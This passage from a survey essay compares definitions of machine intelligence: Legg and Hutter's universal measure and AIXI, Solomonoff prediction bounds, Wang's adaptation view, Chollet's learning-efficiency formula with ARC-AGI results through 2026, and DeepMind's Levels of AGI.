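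The generalist scores 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60. The specialist plays the board game perfectly but scores only 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.20. An agent that got the full reward everywhere would score 0.875. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score low on their measure because it can only play chess.

An agent's score depends on how fast it learns as well as how well it performs, since an agent that takes a long time to work out an environment usually misses rewards. The measure does not mention people, and Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do on it. Much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses, so they thought a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs.

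### AIXI and the total of all errors

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Its prior gives every computable environment the weight 2^(−K). As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that made those observations likely. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

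The predicting part of AIXI comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to forecast the next item in a sequence by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of all computable hypotheses. In 1978 he proved a limit on the error of this method. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the result by comparing the method's forecasts with forecasts made from the true probabilities. The squared difference between the two, averaged over the sequences that could occur and summed over infinitely many steps, has a finite total, which is limited by the complexity of the true process, K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the limit as K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

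The proof is short for a sequence that follows a fixed rule with no randomness. If the shortest program for the rule has K bits, the forecaster gives the rule a starting weight of 2^(−K). Let p be the probability that the forecaster gives, at each step, to the symbol that comes next. The product of all these values of p is the probability it gives to the whole sequence. This product never falls below 2^(−K), because the true rule always predicts correctly and so keeps contributing its full weight. The values of −ln p therefore add up to at most K × ln 2. Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the shortfalls 1 − p also add up to at most K × ln 2.

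For a rule of 100 bits the limit is about 69, so the forecaster can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less at most 138 times in an endless sequence. Because their total is finite, the shortfalls must shrink towards zero. The theorem does not determine when the errors will come. A sequence can look simple for a million steps and then change, and the theorem still holds because a rule that includes the change takes more bits to write down and so has a higher limit.

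Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to ravens, writing 1 for each black raven and 0 for any other colour. An endless string of 1s has a very short program, so the forecaster soon gives a high probability to the next raven being black, though that probability never reaches 1. The chance of an exception is tiny, but it is slightly higher after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because the rounder number is simpler to describe.

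### Whether the mistakes ever end

Under both theories, an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For the first twelve, the player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". Any sensible person then says "yes" to the thirteenth, but the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer. Their formula supports this because a game with a deadly exception at note thirteen needs a longer program than a game without one, and so gets less weight. If the exception adds ten bits to the program, the deadly game has 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight, so "yes" does better on average.

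Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. Legg and Hutter consider such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They would count even an absurdly large table of stored answers as intelligent, provided it worked. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people do not usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. The table of stored answers could have very high universal intelligence, but it would have no intelligence in Wang's sense because its responses are fixed.

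For machines that someone could build, Wang has the stronger argument about error. Given any forecasting program that a computer can run, someone can write a second program that works out the first one's guess at each step and then produces the opposite symbol, much as Turing's machine D contradicted M. Solomonoff's ideal forecaster would learn the resulting sequence, because it follows a definite rule, but the first program would get every symbol wrong for ever. No real machine can therefore have Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable sequence. The example does not show that everyday mistakes will persist, because few environments outside games and fraud produce sequences like this.

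Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a forecaster that only approximates the ideal one. They measured the gap by η, the extra prediction loss in bits over the whole run. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η. In the worst case it is of the order of η × 2^K, and infinitely many environments come close to that bound. For η = 0.01 and an environment of 30 bits, that is roughly ten million. A forecaster can do badly in a rare situation with little effect on its average error, but its error will be large in an environment where that situation always arises. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why AI systems can score well on benchmarks and still fail on unusual tasks.

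Solomonoff's theorem is still useful in the dispute over human mistakes, because it separates the errors a learner has to make from the rest. If a rule contains 100 arbitrary bits, no forecaster can know them in advance, and on average any forecaster will guess about half of them wrong. Even a learner with unlimited computing power makes mistakes at the start. These mistakes are part of learning and become rarer as evidence accumulates, and a learner gains nothing by making more of them than it needs to. Wang could accept that and add that real learners will always be near the start of some task, because new tasks keep arriving.

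### Objections to the universal measure

Nobody can compute a universal intelligence score, because finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run on without any sign of whether they will stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

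This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't show how to measure intelligence in practice. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to grade the difficulty of letter puzzles in a test that people have taken. For example, "a, d, g, j" (answer m) has a complexity of 9. Legg and Veness returned to the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) because, they wrote, building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward."

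The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. In the toy example, if another machine described the board game in 1 bit and the paying button in 3, the generalist's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and the specialist's would rise from 0.20 to about 0.54, reversing their order.

Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without a restriction on the machine, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets a score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI, when built around one machine and scored with another, can come close to the minimum.

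Their most striking construction is a "dogmatic" prior. It takes any fixed way of behaving, such as always pressing the left button, and gives half the total weight to an environment that acts normally while the agent follows this habit but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent presses left, this environment behaves exactly like the normal one, so no observation counts against it. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left unless the reward it expects from doing so falls almost to zero, and it never discovers that pressing another button would not have ended its rewards. With such a prior, AIXI could go on predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half.

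Leike and Hutter note that the error bounds for pure prediction still hold when the machine changes, because the change adds only a constant to K. A forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. So even with unlimited computing power, an agent can keep making mistakes about actions it never tries. One remedy is to make it explore by sometimes taking actions it expects to be worse. The best-known version of AIXI that explores has to take some actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

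One reply is that the machines that cause the problem are contrived. For instance, the one that makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime has no programs shorter than that lifetime. One could require a machine that can simulate ordinary machines, and be simulated by them, with only a little extra code. Leike and Hutter answer that one must then choose which machine counts as ordinary, and an earlier attempt to identify a natural one failed. Human preferences about what is simple therefore still affect Legg and Hutter's measure through the choice of machine, so their description of it as objective is too strong.

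*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to favor simpler ones. Legg and Hutter defend the razor partly on the grounds that IQ tests reward its use, which is an awkward argument for a definition meant to be independent of people. Their better argument is that nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some have to count for more. This weighting also lets them set aside the No Free Lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights.

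### Does Wang's definition let in too much?

Wang assessed definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. He admired the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but doubted that it was close to ordinary usage or fruitful for research. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies the same criteria to six kinds of definition and prefers one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it.

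The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's article in 2020. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, called the article thoughtful but wanted a wider definition. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined only intelligence and not AI. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), thought success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

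Their suggestion bears on the definition's most obvious weakness, which is that a very feeble learner seems to qualify if adaptation is the attempt to learn, whether or not it succeeds. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, accepts this and says that a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn. Xu also relaxes "insufficient" resources to "limited" ones, so that ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent. He reserves the word "general" for systems that adapt to an open environment, an idea he later applied to hallucinations.

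Wang's own version is stricter than the objection suggests. A spam filter that updates its word counts learns from experience, but nobody can give it a new kind of task, so it is not open in the sense Wang requires. Wang also treats intelligence as a matter of degree. One system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire more forms of knowledge, reorganize what it knows in more complicated ways, or adapt more efficiently.

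That answers the objection that the definition treats microbes and people as equals, but it provides no scale. Wang doubts that a fixed set of problems could provide one, because a developer can train a system to solve those problems and leave it unable to learn anything else. The definition therefore describes the kind of system to look for, but deciding whether a particular machine has reached AGI requires another standard for how much adaptation is enough.

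It may also leave out some very capable systems. Xu thinks typical machine-learning systems show intelligence while they are training but not afterwards, when their abilities no longer change. A language model adjusts to what a user tells it during a conversation, but it is debatable whether that counts as learning. If it doesn't, a model could outscore every person on an exam without showing any intelligence, while the microbe, if it learns, would show a little.

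## Chollet's definition by learning efficiency (2019 to 2025)

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) shared Wang's doubt that a high score on a fixed set of problems shows intelligence, but he wanted a definition that researchers could turn into a test, and he based his on learning efficiency. He also defended measuring machines against people, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid, and published a set of puzzles to accompany the theory.

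### Two ways to buy skill

A developer can make a system good at a known task without making it any better at learning other tasks, either by building in the necessary knowledge, as IBM's programmers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations in a table, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples of a video game, the program would play that game superbly, because every possible position would be close to a stored one, but it would still play a different game very badly.

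Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. The system could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that also works for many other things. But Deep Blue won at chess without most of the planning, reasoning and learning that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed in 1973 as part of the game. Researchers had assumed that a chess champion would need all of them.

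Chollet uses this point against the complaint that critics move the goalposts each time a machine succeeds. He thinks the complaint confuses the intelligence of the people who wrote the program with the program they produced. The reply is fair, but critics could use it to dismiss any success unless they say beforehand what would count as intelligence.

Chollet requires a test to be new to both the system and its developers. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program, the engineer has done the intelligent part, and the program can answer only that question. Chollet calls success under this condition developer-aware generalization.

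### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, a fixed program that performs one task. During training, the system sees situations, produces a program to respond to them, receives feedback and updates itself. The last program then handles new situations without the system's help. Under this definition, when a developer trains a neural network on a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence.

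In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], summed over C

- The scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that the system can learn.
- θ (theta) is the skill that counts as solving task T. Skill means a program's total score, averaged over all the test runs that could occur.
- ω (omega) is the value of reaching that skill. Someone has to choose it, and it makes scores on different tasks comparable.
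- C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- GD is generalization difficulty.
- P is the system's priors.
- E is its experience.

The last three all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the K of Legg and Hutter's formula, which Chollet writes as H. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches θ on the task. H(Sol | X) is the number of bits someone would still need to write Sol if they already had X. Then:

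P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, Dₜ)] / H(Sol), summed over training steps t

GD = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol)

S₀ is the system before training, Sₜ is the system at step t, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Train is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations.

P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. E adds up the information at each step that is relevant to the solution and still new to the system, so repeating a lesson adds to E only if the learner missed part of it the first time. GD is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that fits the training. Chollet describes GD in words as the share that these two things explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and only the formula fits his examples.

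If the simplest program that fits the training data also passes the test, the task's generalization difficulty (GD) is 0 and it adds nothing to the score. Chollet concludes that a system that always picks the simplest explanation of its data can succeed only where nothing new happens. For example, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule, "true if the number is above 0", fits both, but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that copies the label of the nearest known number succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

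The example doesn't amount to a rejection of the preference for simplicity in Solomonoff's and Legg and Hutter's theories, though it looks like one. Solomonoff's forecaster also gives some weight to longer rules, so it never relies on the shortest alone. And if the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The two labelled numbers do not determine the label of the third, so any learner that has to answer risks a mistake.

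### Equal skill from unequal experience

Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits, and two learners each know 20 of them at the start, so P is 0.2 for both. Four lessons of 20 bits each supply the other 80.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time. It receives 80 bits of new, relevant information, so E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 10 bits at a time, so it needs each lesson twice. The first showing contains 20 bits that are new to it, and the second contains the 10 it missed. That makes 30 bits a lesson and 120 in all, so E is 1.2.

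Suppose also that the shortest program that handles the four lessons leaves out details the lessons did not need, so that even with the starting knowledge it is 40 bits short of the solution. GD is then 0.4. Both learners finish with exactly the skill required, and θ, ω and the probability of success are all 1. A third system has the whole solution built in.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
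| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

An ordinary exam would give all three the same score. The formula ranks the fast learner first and gives the ready-made solution a score of zero, because nothing on the test is new to it.

The score also depends on the probability that the learner reaches the required skill. If the fast learner reached it after only half of the curricula it might meet, its score would fall to 0.20, below that of a slow learner who always reaches it. But a learner can guess wrongly fifty times during training without lowering its score, provided that it needs no extra information as a result. Mistakes in the test count only if they bring the average test score below θ, and whoever sets θ decides how much error to tolerate. An advocate of the reliability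 standard could require a perfect score, while someone hiring a paralegal would set θ lower.

### Why Chollet measures against people

Chollet agrees with Gopnik that people are not general, but he still uses them as the standard for intelligence. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. It makes sense to speak of general fitness because someone who runs well will probably also swim and climb fairly well, though no athlete could survive on Venus. Similarly, people can learn algebra and the piano, which are far from the problems that shaped human thinking, but they can handle very few of the problems that are conceivable. They cannot reliably multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they are bad at four-dimensional puzzles. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points by eye, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

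He therefore calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, a phrase critics later found contradictory. Every measure of intelligence needs a scope, because someone has to decide which tasks matter. Chollet thinks the range of tasks relevant to people is the only one we can currently recognize and assess. We are slow to see intelligence in an octopus's camouflage, for instance, because it is unlike anything we do. He concludes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary", and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale.

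The argument that a human yardstick is legitimate is strong. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on human preferences, through the choice of reference machine, and Chollet at least states his choice openly. His claim that the yardstick is necessary is harder to defend. His argument shows only that a test needs some scope, and people sometimes assess machines on tasks that no human can do, such as searching billions of chess positions. He could reply that such a machine is intelligent relative to its own scope, and that "general AI" is the name for the human case. That would make the human yardstick a matter of definition rather than necessity.

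Chollet's measure sets no upper limit on machines. He saw no reason why a machine could not generalize better than people or cover a broader range of tasks.

### Core knowledge

If a test is to compare learning, the learners should start with similar knowledge. Chollet took his list of permitted priors from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions that infants bring to the world and largely share with other animals. It has four parts:

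- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

A fair test should describe these priors in full and require no other knowledge. It should not use language, pictures of cats, or even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means. Chollet thinks that a machine with less than core knowledge would be at a disadvantage, and that a machine with much more should not take the test, because its score could come from knowledge its developers supplied. He admits that psychologists have not settled which priors are innate, so the list is a reasonable guess.

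Chollet's human standard leaves out most human flaws. Neither his formula nor his list of priors includes tiredness, prejudice or forgetting. Each task starts afresh, so the formula doesn't measure whether a system forgets what it learned earlier. Deliberately getting a sum wrong would help a machine in Turing's game, but it gains nothing under Chollet's definition.

A test based on core knowledge uses flat space, visible objects and small numbers, all of which people handle well, and avoids ten-digit multiplication and four-dimensional space. A machine with excellent learning ability but no sense of objects could fail it badly. Critics can therefore object that the test favours human strengths, but they have little basis for saying that it mistakes human flaws for intelligence.

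### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and must produce the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. A grid can have up to 30 cells a side and ten colours. In one puzzle the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern, in another move a red shape until it touches a blue one, and in a third find the object that appears most often. The corpus had 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private so that nobody could prepare for them.

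An answer counted only if every cell was right, but solvers had three tries. Chollet allowed this because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous or a solver might slip when filling in the grid. The extra tries were the test's only allowance for ordinary human error, and machines got them too.

Human scores on ARC depend on who is tested. Chollet reported that three people with high IQs worked separately and that at least one of them solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* lists some later results. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but nobody has said how they were selected. A separate study recruited 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation set. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 99% of the public evaluation set. The claim that people can solve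 ARC is therefore true of groups but not of the average worker.

Language models did very poorly on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, even though a simple program that tries out combinations of operations could have reached up to 50% years earlier. Entries in public competitions that limited computing power did better. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score in its contest rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

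### The price of o3's answers

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. The preview scored 75.7% on a set of 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles and did not explain how much that helped. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model.

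On the 400 public puzzles, o3's cheaper setting scored 82.8%, well above the online workers' 64%. The comparison is rough because paid workers differ in how hard they try, but by this measure o3 already outscored an average person on a test designed to be easy for people.

Chollet had written in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. He now called o3 a genuine breakthrough and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks. In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small procedures and retrieved whichever one suited the question, so they failed when none did. OpenAI had not published the details of how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning to assemble a new procedure for each puzzle. He still did not think o3 was AGI, since it failed some very easy puzzles, and he said passing ARC had never been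 meant to prove AGI.

ARC Prize currently estimates that the cheaper setting cost about $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The expensive run solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles for about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

Chollet's formula ignores all this because it counts information, and o3 saw the same few examples of each rule as a person. In 2019 he mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions, but he thought information was the more useful measure at the time. After o3, ARC Prize required its results to include cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". That is closer to Wang's definition, which includes limits on time and memory, than to Chollet's 2019 formula.

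Wang's point that checking every possibility hardly counts as intelligent is a good reason for the change, but dollars are a poor unit for a theory. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted ARC Prize's first cost estimate for the public set, $6,677 for the cheaper run. ARC Prize later changed its estimates twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models, although o3's answers had not changed. A price depends on the cost of chips and electricity and on a company's margin, so a fall in any of these would make the same system look more intelligent.

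### ARC-AGI-2 and the end of the format

The first set of puzzles had known weaknesses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most rules took only one or two steps of reasoning, some types of rule were common, and brute-force search solved many of the puzzles. ARC Prize found that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could reach 81% on the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the grid format and core knowledge priors but aimed to remove puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve.

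Many of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC Prize also tested them on people more carefully than before, giving each to about nine or ten participants and keeping only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle in the second set, compared with 30 seconds in the first.

IntuitionLabs reports that no system on the public leaderboard had passed 5% in early 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best contest score that year as 24.03%, at 20 cents a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 54% by December 2025. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

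The contest entries, which have to run offline on a small budget, caught up by December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) adds that the winning system used open-source AI. Contest budgets come to well under a dollar per puzzle, so cost no longer separates people from machines on these puzzles.

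In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine as good as people at ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the idea highly speculative and compared it with the hopes people once had for chess. Results from 2026 suggest that it was too optimistic. Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both sets of puzzles at negligible cost but did badly at the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

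Chollet had proposed another criterion when o3 appeared. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This explains why ARC Prize builds a new benchmark when one is solved. It also answers the charge that ARC Prize keeps changing its standard, since the goal was always to run out of such tasks. But no list of solved puzzles can show that a system meets this criterion, because a new puzzle could still show that it falls short.

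### Is it one narrow aptitude?

Some very small, specialized systems do well on ARC. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, with training and answering together taking a little over four hours on one chip. That is better than the online workers' average, but the model can only solve grid puzzles, so a good score is not enough to show general intelligence.

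Case and Danger answer in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the test was meant to detect only a bare minimum of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On this reading, failing ARC counts against a system, but passing it proves little. The drop in scores between versions supports them. Cognizant's model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so much of its success on the first version probably came from regularities in that set of problems.

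Their own program, AlexNot, uses no neural network. It searches for rules using hand-written versions of core knowledge, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A variant works out the equations behind real measurements in physics and business, which suggests the approach is useful beyond coloured grids.

Reading ARC as a test of the bare minimum keeps the benchmark defensible, but it means giving up Chollet's larger hope for it in 2019. Chollet also admitted that nobody had validated ARC the way psychologists validate an IQ test, by checking whether the test's scores predict performance elsewhere.

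*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a similar doubt about his definition. It accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet did not claim that it does. He said that many definitions could be valid and that his was meant to be useful for research.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

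As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexities in the formula, so P, E and GD are unknown for any real system. The values ω are a matter of judgement, and the average covers a scope that may contain infinitely many tasks. ARC does not supply the missing numbers. Chollet acknowledged that it does not measure how much generalization each puzzle requires, and he hoped that human success rates might provide an estimate.

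Chollet also offered a simpler procedure for practical use, which does not require Kolmogorov complexity. The evaluator chooses tasks that both systems can learn, makes sure that their priors are similar, fixes a level of skill, and sees which system reaches it with less experience. In the worked example, the evaluator would only need to compare the fast learner's four lessons with the slow learner's eight.

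ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 do not follow this procedure. They give every system the same few example grids for each puzzle and count how many puzzles it solves. Chollet recognized this limitation and suggested a better version, in which a solver could ask for more examples and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. So for most of its history, the best-known test of skill-acquisition efficiency has measured whether systems succeed with little experience, not how much experience they need. The two are probably correlated, but a system that could solve a puzzle from one example scores no higher on it than a system that needs three.

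### What a language model already knows

A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written before it is tested on its first puzzle. That training counts as either prior knowledge or experience, depending on when one starts counting experience, and the choice changes the model's score for learning efficiency.

In the worked example, the fast learner began with 20 useful bits. Suppose it had got them by reading, absorbing only one bit each time it came across them. If counting starts before the reading, the first encounter contains 20 new bits, the next 19, and so on down to 1, a total of 210. P falls to 0 and E rises from 0.8 to 2.9. GD can rise by at most 0.2, to 0.6, so the score drops from 0.40 to at most about 0.21, even though the learner and its final skill are the same. Language models learn slowly from vast amounts of text, so for them the choice of starting point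 could make an enormous difference.

One defence of the formula is that it counts only relevant information. Knowledge of Roman history barely counts against a model on a grid puzzle, and no text contains the rule of a puzzle that its maker has kept private. This defence holds for the rules of individual puzzles but not for familiarity with the type of puzzle. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) summarizes ARC Prize's analysis of its 2025 contest. The analysis reported that models used the correct colours for the puzzles' symbols without being told the colour scheme, so their training data had evidently included ARC puzzles. Developers can also turn existing puzzles into many new ones, as Cognizant did, although Chollet had tried to design tasks that would prevent this.

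Experience is easier to measure for a system trained from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that learned from about 1,000 puzzles and solved 44% of the public evaluation set. Vakde argues that, leaving aside language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic data, ARC is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data. This is a reasonable reading under Chollet's rules, because he wanted to exclude systems with far more prior knowledge than people have.

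Excluding language models would mean excluding almost every system now called a candidate for AGI. The human standard has a similar problem, because it was set by adults with decades of experience of pictures, games and quite possibly puzzles, and nobody can measure their P and E either. Chollet answers that the puzzles require nothing adults have learned, but he never tested infants, and he left open whether practice would raise human scores. A score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore good evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, but how efficiently it acquired that ability, which is what the definition measures, remains unknown.

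## Definitions by human-level performance (2023 to 2025)

Chollet's measure depends on how much a system knew before the test, which nobody knows for language models. Definitions by human-level performance avoid this problem because a skill counts the same whether a system learned it from ten examples or ten billion. But anyone writing such a definition has to decide which people to compare the system with, which tasks to use and how many mistakes to allow. A team at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a scored list of abilities in October 2025.

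### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions and decided against a single threshold for AGI. They modeled their grid on the standard levels of driving automation. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The paper's example ratings date from September 2023.

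| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing the work through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
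| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To be rated Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median of people who are literate and fluent in English. For a general rating, it must reach the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier definitions meant, while OpenAI's Charter described something nearer to Virtuoso. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines AGI as Competent AGI, but describes it as roughly median human-level intelligence. That is an easier standard for any skill most people lack, since the median adult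 plays chess much worse than the median chess player.

*Levels of AGI* (2023) rated the language models of its time Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. It therefore classed them as Emerging AGI, the lowest general rating above zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarized the 2023 paper as denying that these systems were AGI at any level, which isn't quite right.

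Morris and colleagues ignore how a system does a task because there is no agreed way to detect consciousness or understanding in a machine, and because language models had succeeded without learning as people do. They also count a system's ability to do a job even if no employer uses the system, because laws or public opinion might keep employers from using a capable one.

In the general column of their scheme, Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, which they consider essential because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. This requirement is consistent with a scheme based on performance rather than process if learning is itself a task, since a tester can teach a system something new and see whether it can then do it. They cite Chollet on the point, but their scheme would give a slow learner and a fast one the same credit if both reached the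 threshold.

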